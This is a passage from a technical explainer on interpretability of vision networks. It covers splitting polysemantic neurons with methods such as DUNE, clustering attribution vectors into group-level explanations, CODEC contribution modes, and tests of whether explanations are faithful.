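For the real channels, the researchers measured each new channel's response on new images, as a percentage of the original channel's response:

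| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second category | −21% | 125% | 0% |

These results support the assumption more directly than the appearance of the clusters does. Removing one set of connections eliminated the response to one category and left the response to the other largely intact. The remaining response can exceed 100% because some of the removed connections inhibited it. However, the researchers tested only channels whose average attribution vectors already differed, so the results do not show how many other polysemantic channels this method could split.

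Because the new channels are real parts of the network, one can create a synthetic image for each. The image for the clock channel still contained faint cauliflower patterns, probably because of the shared connections. The method's main limitation is that it needs labels, so it can't find two meanings within one category, or a meaning such as a texture that is not strongly linked to any category. Hesse and colleagues also applied it only to pairs of categories and to the last convolutional layer, where features are more likely to match the labels.

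### DUNE

Bağcı and colleagues' method, DUNE, also builds the split into the network but doesn't need labels or a fixed number of parts. Their main experiments used DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained on images without category labels. They split the 768 output units of the last layer's MLP, each a weighted sum of 3,072 upstream units.

DUNE first collects the cases that activate a unit most, where a case is one patch of one image. It samples two patches from each ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million patches, and keeps the 400,000 with the highest activation, or about 16%. These cover a much wider range of responses than PURE's 100 images. For each case, DUNE computes the exact contribution of every upstream unit and rescales the contribution vector to length 1.

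DUNE then clusters these vectors with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups. HDBSCAN links neighbouring vectors, counting those in sparse regions as further apart than they are, and removes the longest links first. This breaks the vectors up into groups, which can become clusters if they have at least a minimum size. HDBSCAN can leave ambiguous vectors between the groups unassigned, which should help with neurons like the lacewing one, where k-means forces all the remaining images into a single group. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster for a unit, DUNE does not split that unit.

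The user still influences the number of clusters. The minimum cluster size was usually 1,000 cases, but the researchers adjusted it or the number of cases to get about as many subunits as the rival methods had features.

#### Dividing the weights

DUNE creates one subunit per cluster and represents each cluster by an average of its contribution vectors, giving more weight to the vectors that clearly belong to it. It then divides the unit's weights among the subunits, one upstream unit at a time. With two subunits, let a be the larger of the two clusters' average contributions from that upstream unit, ignoring the sign, and b the smaller. If

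ρ · a > b

the subunit with the larger contribution gets the whole weight. Otherwise, each subunit gets half. With more than two, several subunits can share a weight that the others do not get. DUNE tries values of the margin ρ from 0.05 to 1 and keeps the one for which each subunit responds most selectively to its own cluster. It divides the bias too, in proportion to the average share of the weights that each subunit received.

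In the clock and cauliflower example, the digits weight goes to the clock subunit and the florets weight goes to the cauliflower subunit. Bright patches contribute equally to both clusters and faces contribute to neither, so DUNE halves these weights. The clock subunit gets (3, 0, 0.5, −1) and the cauliflower subunit gets (0, 2, 0.5, −1), which add up to the original. Here is how the two methods would divide three responses:

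| Picture | Original channel | Hesse and colleagues: clock, cauliflower, residual | DUNE: clock, cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 7 | 7, 1, 1 | 6.5, 0.5 |
| Cauliflower | 7 | 1, 7, 1 | 0.5, 6.5 |
| Clock and a face | 3 | 3, −3, −3 | 4.5, −1.5 |

The last row shows why the subunits must be able to return negative numbers. If each had its own ReLU, the −1.5 would become 0 and the total would be 4.5 instead of 3.

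The example also shows a weakness of DUNE for explaining inhibition. DUNE uses cases that strongly activate the unit to learn how to divide the weights. An upstream unit that suppresses only one of the meanings may be nearly inactive in these cases, so DUNE would divide its weight equally between the subunits and hide the difference.

#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

The main alternative to splitting neurons is to describe a layer with the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. Anthropic (2023) searched for other units, arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is spread over several neurons, which splitting neurons one at a time cannot do. But its output only approximates the original activations, so replacing them with that output can change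 what the network does.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with seven sparse autoencoders and several other methods. Their coherence score measures how similar DINOv2's representations are for the 100 images that activate a unit most. SIM@1 describes each unit by a single concept and measures how well that concept predicts the unit's activation on new images, including images that activate it weakly. Accuracy is how often a classifier gets the right category from the reconstructed activations, and R² is the share of the variation in the original activations that the method reproduces.

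| Method | Coherence | SIM@1 | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% | 57.2% |

DUNE had the highest coherence and SIM@1 of all the methods tested, though its SIM@1 was only slightly higher than the Archetypal autoencoder's. A SIM@1 of 34.1 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.34. So although the subunits are much easier to describe than the original units, one concept still explains only about 12% of the variation in a typical subunit's response.

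Any division of the weights, even a random one, leaves accuracy unchanged if the parts add up to the original, so unchanged accuracy is not evidence that DUNE found the right meanings. Random divisions scored much worse than DUNE on the measures of meaning, so DUNE's gains do not come simply from having more units.

They also tried clusters of activations as new directions. These had even higher coherence than DUNE but much lower SIM@1. They have an advantage on coherence because it measures similarity in the same activation space that produced them. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered coherence but slightly raised SIM@1, so the choice of clustering method has a less clear effect than the use of contributions.

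In another test, three vision-language models chose the more coherent of two sets of images, each containing the top nine images for a unit from a different method. DUNE won 67% of its comparisons and the original units won 43%. Semi-NMF, an older method that describes activations as sums of a few components, won 78%, though it reproduced the original activations poorly.

#### Stability across runs

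The researchers ran each method three times on the same data and measured how similar the resulting directions were. The average similarity was 91.7% for DUNE, 86.9% for the Archetypal autoencoder (the most stable of the autoencoders), and 13.3% for the simplest autoencoder.

The comparison favours DUNE because it has no random starting point, whereas each autoencoder run started from different random weights. DUNE's runs differed only because the software that speeds up the clustering gives slightly different numbers each time. That such small differences changed the subunits at all is slightly worrying. The 91.7% does include a penalty for cases where two runs split a unit into different numbers of parts. A better test of whether the meanings are stable would compare subunits built from different images.

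#### Removing an object from a caption

If a subunit represents one concept, switching it off should affect that concept and little else. Bağcı and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They asked it questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and computed how much each DUNE subunit contributed to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. They then suppressed the subunits that most supported "yes" and asked the model to describe the image.

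They repeated this for 2,955 pairs of an image and an object, with several settings for how many subunits to change and how strongly. The best settings were as follows:

| What they changed | Captions without the target object | Other objects still mentioned | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits | 69% | 56% | 38.9% |
| Features of the Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 53% | 60% | 31.9% |
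| Original units | 55% | 41% | 22.9% |

Both columns matter because a badly damaged caption also leaves out the target. DUNE gave the best compromise, but its captions still lost almost half of the other objects. In one example, the model described a pizza as a flatbread with the same toppings. In another, it left out the dog but mentioned a bird that was not there. The subunits therefore allow more precise changes than whole units, but they do not isolate a concept completely.

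#### Dense, negative and redundant parts

A sparse autoencoder usually represents an image with a few active features. DUNE's subunits are dense, so most of them return a nonzero value for most images, and many of these values are negative. This makes it harder to list what an image contains, because thousands of subunits each respond a little.

DUNE also splits each unit separately, so if 50 units respond partly to dogs, it may produce 50 dog subunits. Removing the duplicates would make the result easier to use, but the subunits would no longer add up to the original units.

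The method works only on linear layers and on convolutions that process one position at a time. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor with unoptimised software, and the model ran about 17% slower afterwards. Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, where it again reproduced the activations exactly, but some autoencoders scored higher on several measures of meaning.

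### How common mixed neurons are

The case for splitting neurons is stronger if many of them have several meanings, but estimates of how many do vary widely. In ResNet-50's penultimate layer, Dreyer and colleagues found that clustering improved visual similarity more for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons than for the rest. Three of the five randomly chosen neurons they showed seemed to have several meanings. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed near the end of Inception V3.

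In one setting, DUNE split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units. This figure isn't a good estimate of how many units are polysemantic, because the researchers chose settings that would produce about four times as many subunits as units. Also, no ReLU or similar function acts on each of these units separately, so there is less reason to expect a single unit to have a single meaning.

Cammarata argues that polysemantic neurons are mostly a fault of particular networks. The evidence on vision comes from InceptionV1 and retrained versions of it. Cammarata trained networks with an improved architecture, whose last-layer neurons were almost all easy to interpret, across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. This is strong evidence that polysemantic neurons are not an inevitable result of limited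 space. It doesn't show that they are rare in networks such as ResNet-50, where Dreyer and colleagues found neurons for lipstick and boars.

Cammarata also reinterprets the most famous example, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues had concluded from synthetic images that it detects cats and cars separately. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. Attributions could help settle this by showing whether the same upstream units drive the response to both. If they do, the neuron would be like the triangle neuron, and splitting it would be a mistake.

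The other recent estimates are for language models and can't be applied to vision. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron that does one job when positive and a different job when negative can therefore count as two poles with one job each. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on how broad a single job can be.

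In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues group a neuron's responses in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the upstream neurons that drive them and the downstream neurons that use them. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues point out that what counts as one concept is partly a choice.

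Some researchers doubt that these results make language models easy to understand. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in the news report, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or piece of a word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. This makes a complete explanation longer, but does not show that individual neurons have several meanings.

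Shone and Dunlap, who also studied language models, judge neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but many neurons could still respond to unrelated inputs. Similarly, an output neuron for "grocery store" has one effect but responds to both rows of fruit and shopfronts. Clustering its attribution vectors could correctly find two reasons for its response, even though the neuron has a single role in the network.

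## From single images to claims about the whole feature

An attribution vector explains a feature's response to one image. Researchers usually want a more general claim, such as that a channel detects digital clocks and cauliflowers. To make such a claim, they have to combine many vectors, and the combined explanation can be wrong even if every vector is right.

### Local, group-level and global explanations

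A *local explanation* covers one image. Here it consists of the image's attribution vector and the activation that vector explains. A *group-level explanation* covers a set of images with one summary, such as the average vector, which should describe every image in the set to within a stated error. A *global explanation* should hold for every input of a stated kind, such as all natural photographs, including those nobody has examined.

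Many researchers use "global" more loosely. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use it for anything that concerns a whole category or dataset. By the definitions above, a summary of a network's flamingo pictures is only a group-level explanation of its "flamingo" logit, because it leaves out the pictures that lower this logit. Researchers can group images by appearance instead of attributions. The method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops a neuron's top images to the region that activates the neuron, clusters the crops, and describes each cluster separately.

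If the source layer is directly below the feature, the feature's weights and bias are already an exact global explanation, because they give the right pre-activation for every input. But they don't show which upstream units are active together in real images. For example, the weights of the clock and cauliflower channel, (3, 2, 1, −2), don't show that glowing digits and florets rarely appear in the same picture.

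Averages can hide such facts too. Suppose a dog-head feature has two pathways that inhibit each other, as in InceptionV1. If l and r are the activations of earlier units for snouts pointing left and right, let the feature's value be

ReLU(l − 3r + 2) + ReLU(r − 3l + 2)

| Image | l, r | Attribution vector | Feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 3, 1 | (3, −3) | 2 |
| Head facing right | 1, 3 | (−3, 3) | 2 |
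| Ambiguous shape | 2, 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In each of the first two rows, the scores cancel, and the value of 2 comes from the bias of whichever pathway is on. These two attribution vectors average to (0, 0), which suggests that neither unit matters. That is false for both images and fits only the ambiguous shape, which does not activate the feature.

Averaging the absolute values of the scores gives (3, 3), which shows that both units matter but not in which direction. Averaging positive and negative scores separately gives each unit averages of 1.5 and −1.5, but hides that one unit excites the feature only when the other inhibits it. Two group-level explanations, one for each direction, describe both images exactly.

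If the source layer is directly below the feature and follows a ReLU, each unit's score has the same sign in every image, so scores can't cancel in this way. The average can still be misleading. The clock's vector, (6, 0, 1, 0), and the cauliflower's, (0, 6, 1, 0), average to (3, 3, 1, 0), which would fit an image of a faint clock beside a faint cauliflower.

### Four premises behind a global claim

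Suppose a researcher finds two groups of attribution vectors and concludes that the feature responds for two reasons. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Each attribution vector is faithful to what the network computed for that image.
2. The images include every kind of input that matters to the feature.
3. Images with similar attribution vectors affect the feature through the same computation.
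4. The groups are real and not artefacts of the map, the clustering method or its settings.

If the attributions are unfaithful, the groups may describe the attribution method instead of the network. If the images are too narrow a sample, the feature may respond for a third reason that they don't show. If different computations can produce similar vectors, one group may contain two reasons. If the groups are artefacts, the number of groups is little evidence of how many reasons there are. Tests of single attributions help test whether the attributions are faithful, and Delzer and Bender's experiments with known groups help test whether the groups are artefacts.

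### Responses below the top of the range

The main objection to the premise about coverage is that most explanations use only a feature's highest activations. PURE, for example, uses 100 images per neuron, and a common rule for labelling neurons keeps only the top 0.5% of activations. The curve detector mixed3b:379 is active in 11% of cases, so this rule would leave out about 95% of its activations.

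In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's nonzero activations into ranges of strength. For each range, they searched for the combination of labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matched the parts of the images where the neuron's activation fell within it. They scored each match by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered together. The best-matching labels changed with the range. Preliminary experiments suggested that the networks use several ranges in their decisions, and so that the weaker activations were not just noise.

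In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. They recorded neurons' activations on texts from labelled categories, such as business and sports news. Each category's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and these distributions often overlapped little in the neurons most strongly associated with a category. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B mainly responded to science and technology. Texts near the middle of its range were about microchips, while texts near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Looking only at the top texts would therefore give a distorted idea of the neuron.

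They tested the ranges by trying to remove one category from a model. Instead of switching off the relevant neurons, they changed a neuron only when its activation was within

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations for that category, and τ sets the width of the range. This reduced the damage to other categories by up to 25 percentage points compared with switching the neurons off. The result supports the idea that ranges matter, but it is weaker evidence about vision. These neurons are entries in a transformer's hidden state and, like the DINOv2 units that DUNE splits, have no ReLU of their own.

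One reply to the objection is that the weakest responses may not mean much. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that in image networks, the lowest activation ranges often had generic labels such as "Sky OR Blue", and that most neurons shared them. Networks with random, untrained weights had similar labels in every range. Leaving out the weakest responses may therefore lose little, but this does not justify leaving out the middle ranges.

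Another reply is to sample more widely. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which studies language models, picks inputs at several high percentiles of a feature's activations, clusters them, and describes each cluster. DUNE uses the top 16% of its sampled patches. Both cover much more than the top 100 images, but neither includes inputs that suppress the feature, such as the duck's bill.

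The remaining option is to make a narrower claim, such as "The 100 strongest responses on ImageNet fall into two groups," which needs no assumption about weaker responses. A broader description has to be tested on a wider range of inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that showing people a neuron's top inputs cannot reveal whether a description fits its weaker activations, or whether everything that fits the description activates the neuron. For example, "clock" might fit every top image even if most clocks don't activate the neuron. The paper instead measures how well a description correlates with the neuron's activation across all inputs.

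### When similar vectors come from different computations

Another objection to the premise about similar vectors is that two images can have identical attribution vectors even though the network processes a unit differently in each. With gradient × activation, a unit's score is the product of its gradient and its activation, so different pairs of values can give the same score. Suppose a unit several layers below the feature has an activation of 6 and a gradient of 1 in one image, and an activation of 1 and a gradient of 6 in another. Its score is 6 in both, but a small increase in its activation would have six times as much effect on the feature in the second image, because different ReLUs are on between the unit and the feature.

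This can't happen if the source layer is directly below the feature, because the gradient there is the feature's weight, which is the same for every image. Equal scores then mean equal upstream activations wherever the weight is not zero, so the feature receives the same effective input. The premise therefore holds for that one step, but equal scores don't show how the upstream units reached those values, which matters if one of them already responds to both clocks and cauliflowers.

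Computing a further attribution vector for every upstream unit would add up to 480 vectors per image, because the layer below has 480 channels. It takes less compute to remove the same upstream units for both images and compare how the feature's responses change. If the responses change differently, the images did not share a computation. If they change in the same way, that is better evidence of a shared computation than similar vectors alone, but only for the units removed.

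### What different summaries keep and lose

Researchers have summarised a network's behaviour on many images by counting, averaging and ranking, and each of these loses different information.

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), an early example of counting, is an interactive tool that summarises how InceptionV1 recognises each ImageNet category. For every image, it records the few most active channels in each layer and counts how often each channel appears among them. It also measures how strongly each channel drives each channel in the next layer, and counts how often each input is among the five strongest. It then uses PageRank, an algorithm for finding important points in a network of links, to select the channels and connections to show.

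For "tench", a fish, the resulting graph contained many channels for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish until a middle layer. Most of the training pictures show a person holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", a spiny, venomous fish that people do not usually hold, contained no channels for people. These graphs suggest that the network uses hands to recognise a tench, but removing the hand channels would be a stronger test.

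Counting how often each channel is among the strongest doesn't show which channels occur together. If two channels are each among the strongest in 60 of 100 images, they could appear together in as few as 20 images or as many as 60. Counting only the most active channels and the largest influences also leaves out inhibition. A channel that is active for almost everything looks important everywhere. Hohman and colleagues found five such channels, including one that responds to the frame of the image, and had to exclude them and recompute all the graphs.

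#### Prototypes

Averaging within groups keeps more of the combinations. Dreyer and colleagues compute an attribution vector for every training image of a category, with one score per channel and the category's logit as the target. They then describe these vectors as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

p(**ν**) = Σ λᵢ N(**ν**; **μ**ᵢ, **Σ**ᵢ)

Here **ν** is an attribution vector, λᵢ is the share of images in cloud i, **μ**ᵢ is the cloud's centre, and **Σ**ᵢ describes how much the scores vary and which ones vary together. Each centre is a *prototype*, a typical way of recognising the category.

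Subtracting the nearest prototype from a new image's vector, **ν** − **μ**ᵢ, then shows how the two differ. For one picture of a flamingo, the difference was positive for a water channel and negative for a red channel, so the network relied more on water and less on colour than usual. The comparison reveals evidence that is missing from an image, which can't be seen from the image's attribution vector alone.

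To test whether prototypes separate known groups, the researchers mixed pictures from eight related animal categories, fitted eight prototypes, and tried to assign new pictures to the right category. With layer-wise relevance propagation, they assigned 56%, 67% and 71% of the pictures correctly in three networks, compared with between 25% and 42% using activations and 12.5% by guessing. Part of the advantage over activations may come from the choice of target, because attributions for a category's logit already contain information about the category.

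The user chooses the number of prototypes. For "carton", one prototype consisted mainly of the Chinese watermark that SpRAy had also found. The network used cat features to recognise pictures of cats sitting in cartons as cartons, and these pictures lay far from the prototypes. With more prototypes, they were given a separate one. More prototypes generally separated the known groups better but were less stable across subsets of the data. Fitting the clouds also takes a lot of data. With 512 channels, each **Σ**ᵢ has more than 130,000 distinct entries, but an ImageNet category has only about 1,300 training images.

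#### The strategic cluster graph

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) replace a layer's channels with a smaller set of concepts, which are activation patterns shared across images. They write each image's activations as a sum of non-negative amounts of these concepts, then use integrated gradients to score how much each concept contributes to the category's logit. Their *strategic cluster graph* is a UMAP plot of these scores, with each image coloured by its highest-scoring concept.

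The highest-scoring concept in each image also helps connect single images to the whole category. A concept's *prevalence* is the share of images in which it scores highest, and its *reliability* is the network's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel scored highest in 90% of images. A pile of round, yellow objects was a much less reliable cue, with 40% accuracy. The graph also helped explain mistakes, such as an orange that the network classified as a lemon because of its peel.

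Keeping only the highest-scoring concept in each image discards the contributions of the others. If peel texture contributed 5 and a wedge shape contributed 4 in every image, peel texture would have a prevalence of 100% and the wedge shape 0%, even though the wedge shape supplied almost half the evidence.

#### Cluster paths

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) clusters the activations of several layers separately and describes each image by its sequence of clusters, such as 2→5→1. When two images end in the same cluster, their sequences show which clusters each passed through in earlier layers.

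They tested the method on a network that had to distinguish cats from dogs. In training, 90% of the pictures had a coloured patch that gave away the answer, red for cats and blue for dogs. When the researchers randomised the colours, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, so the network clearly relied on the patch. Three paths covered almost all of the images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
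|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

For a second network, which classified hair colour, they measured how well another model could predict the network's answer from the path alone. The predictions were right 71% of the time using only the final layer's cluster and 81% using the whole path. Dividing the final layer into finer clusters raised accuracy to about 90%. But predicting the network's answer does not show why it gave that answer, and the final layer is already close to the answer.

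The paths also don't record how far apart images are. Two nearly identical images get different paths if they fall on either side of a cluster's boundary. This may be why only 78% of cluster assignments stayed the same when images were slightly shifted or rescaled, while accuracy was still 92%. Because the clusters come from activations, an irrelevant aeroplane in the background could also change an image's path. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the researchers found 28,712 different paths. The 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images, so a short list of paths would not be a global explanation.

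### Reasons that overlap

Clustering gives each image one reason, but an image can have several. A picture of a clock beside a cauliflower would activate the clock and cauliflower channel for both reasons at once:

| Picture | Attribution vector | Nearest cluster centre | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | (6, 0, 1, 0) | Clock | Clock |
| Cauliflower | (0, 6, 1, 0) | Cauliflower | Cauliflower |
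| Both | (6, 6, 2, 0) | Equally far from both | Clock + cauliflower |

The method CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, looks for parts that can be added in this way. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied it mainly to ResNet-50, in four steps:

1. Choose a target. They mostly use the logit of whichever category the network ranks highest for the image.
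2. Compute how much each hidden unit contributes to the target, and add up the contributions over all positions in a channel.
3. Collect the results for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in a table, with a row for each channel and a column for each image.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild every column from a limited number of recurring parts, called *modes*.

For the second step, they use the same formula as conductance, the version of integrated gradients for hidden units. The contribution of unit j is

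Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) (dhⱼ/dα) dα

where y is the target, hⱼ is the unit's activation, and α goes from 0 to 1 as the input changes from a baseline to the actual image. Each small change in the unit's activation counts in proportion to its effect on the target at that moment. The researchers approximate the integral with ten steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so a layer's contributions may not add up exactly to the change in the target.

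In the fourth step, the autoencoder approximates an image's contributions **c** as

**c** ≈ **Dz**

Each column of **D** is a mode, a list of nonnegative channel weights. The vector **z** contains the *loadings*, the amounts of each mode in the image. Training minimises the squared difference between **c** and **Dz**. K-means can be written in the same form, but with a single 1 in **z** and zeros elsewhere. In CODEC, several loadings can be nonzero, and a channel can belong to several modes.

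Melander and colleagues used three times as many modes as channels. Their autoencoder maps each loading to a value between 0 and 1, then sets it to zero if it is below a threshold. In the main experiments the threshold was 0.9, so each mode was practically either on or off. On average, the modes accounted for 85% of the variation in the contributions.

The target changes with the predicted category, so these modes describe how the network reaches its answers in general. To explain a single feature, one would use that feature as the target for every image, which the method allows. The researchers also tried other targets, including the difference between the two highest logits.

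#### How contributions change with depth

In every layer of ResNet-50, the contributions were sparser than the activations, so fewer channels affected the answer than were active. The researchers measured this with the Hoyer index, which for n channels is

(√n − ‖**c**‖₁ / ‖**c**‖₂) / (√n − 1)

The two norms are the L1 and L2 norms used earlier to select images. The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. The index rose with depth, and the contributions became more varied. When the researchers averaged the contributions for each category, they needed more principal components to capture 95% of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones, and more for contributions than for activations.

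For each channel, they then summed the positive and negative contributions separately over all positions. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This correlation weakened with depth, and channels in later layers mostly had contributions of one sign. The researchers suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are similar across neighbouring positions, and that contributions of both signs help remove this redundancy.

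The architecture may explain part of the trend. After its last convolutional block, ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions and multiplies the average by one weight per category. A channel in that block therefore affects a given category's logit in the same direction everywhere in the image. In earlier layers, a channel can excite the logit at one position and inhibit it at another. Averaging over positions or images is therefore most likely to hide opposing effects in early layers.

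#### Removing and keeping channels

To test whether the modes affect the network's answers, the researchers found the mode whose loadings best matched each category. They then removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode, or kept only those channels.

For the spider category "black widow", the researchers used the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and hardly affected other categories. When only the selected channels were kept, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 categories, modes made from contributions identified the important channels more reliably than modes made from activations, and fewer removals were enough to eliminate a category. Removing channels became sharply more effective around the middle of the network. The researchers also combined all the modes associated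 with dogs. After they removed these modes' channels from late layers, the network could no longer classify dogs, but most other categories were intact.

These tests show that the selected channels matter for a category. They are weaker evidence that each mode is a separate reason, because the researchers chose the modes by category and removed the channels for every image. A simpler method might find the same channels. The mode that best matched "panda" had a correlation of 0.6 with the plain average contribution for panda pictures. Removing the channels with the highest averages instead would show how much the decomposition adds.

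Pictures of what activates a mode give some evidence of finer parts. Two middle-layer modes associated with "violin" picked out shiny wood and hands in pictures from several categories. In a model of the retina, single modes drove different cells through similar visual patterns. When several modes drove a cell at once, the pattern it responded to depended on the combination of modes.

The results for a vision transformer, ViT-B, were weaker, but they included an example of why activations can mislead. In the model's later layers, removing the channels most prominent in a category's activation modes harmed other categories more than the chosen one. The researchers suggest that some of these channels represent a category while suppressing its logit, much as a duck-eye channel can be highly active and still inhibit the banana feature.

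#### How many modes, and what they omit

Restarting the autoencoder from different random weights gave nearly the same results. But the researchers compared the sum of all modes associated with a category, so this doesn't show that each mode is stable. Larger dictionaries produced more modes per category without changing the total much, and the researchers consider the extra modes redundant. The number of modes therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the number of reasons.

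Computing the contributions for all 50,000 images took 4.1 hours on one graphics card with integrated gradients and 1.3 hours with a version of gradient × activation. Training an autoencoder took three to seven minutes per layer.

The modes also use only positive contributions, so they cannot explain why an image failed to activate a feature. For ResNet-50, the selection formula sums each channel's contributions over all positions before discarding negative totals, so it also loses any excitation from a channel that inhibits the target more strongly elsewhere in the image. The researchers suggest including negative contributions in future work. For the duck's bill, this could produce one mode for yellow curved shapes and another for duck eyes, both active in the same image.

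## Testing whether the explanations are right

An explanation of a feature can fail in three places. The attribution scores for one image may misreport what the network computed, the groups found among many images may be artefacts, and a person may misread what the images in a group have in common. Suppose someone finds a group of images for the channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and claims that the channel responds to these images because of the clocks:

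| What can fail | How the claim could be wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution | The units with high scores hardly affect the channel | Change the units or the picture and measure the response |
| The grouping | The same procedure finds equally clear groups where there are none | Repeat it on new images and on a randomised network |
| The meaning | The images share glowing digits, and a scoreboard would do as well | Predict the response to new images |

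### Removing and patching units

A removal test deletes pixels or units and measures how much the target feature's activation changes. If the attribution is right, deleting the elements with the highest scores should lower the activation most. *Pixel flipping*, a common version, deletes elements in order of score and plots the activation after each step. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) applies it to cluster membership by tracking how quickly an image loses the evidence that it belongs to its cluster.

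The test is uninformative if the source layer is directly below the feature, because each unit's score there equals the effect of deleting it by definition. If the source layer is further back, the test can expose errors. In an earlier example, gradient × activation gave a unit for warm colours a score of 12. Deleting this unit lowers the banana feature by only 4, because the yellow channel between them can only fall from 2 to zero, and its weight is 2.

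Patching replaces a unit's activation with its value from another image. If we set the eye channel to 0, its value in the picture of the yellow banana, the pre-activation for the duck's bill rises from −1 to 5. If we instead set the eye channel in the banana picture to 1.5, its value for the duck's bill, the banana's response falls from 7 to 1. Together, the patches show that the eye channel accounts for the suppression in the duck picture and can cause suppression in the banana picture.

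Both tests can create inputs or activations unlike anything the network has seen. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square may lower the activation because the square looks strange, even if it hides no important evidence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) covers regions with a blurred copy of the same picture to reduce this problem. Patching uses values that occur naturally, but their combination may still be unnatural, such as a banana with a duck's eye. A useful control is to change the same number of randomly chosen units with similar activations. Damage that comes only from the strangeness of the edit should also appear in this control.

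Removal can also miss a unit that matters. Suppose a feature returns a + b but never more than 4, and both a and b are 4. Deleting either one changes nothing, while deleting both lowers the feature to 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and considers it common in neural networks. Removal tests should therefore cover groups of units as well as single ones. The paper also warns that patching can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use for that image, so even a large effect can mislead.

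### Randomising the weights

An attribution should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. It also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

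The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed, and its heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on how the heatmaps were compared. In Inception V3, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the originals. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The signed comparison is the relevant one for separating excitation from inhibition.

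Later work showed that passing this check proves little. Binder and colleagues point out that random numbers generated without looking at the network would get one of the best scores, because two sets of random numbers don't correlate. In their removal tests, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, even though both methods do poorly on the weight-randomisation check.

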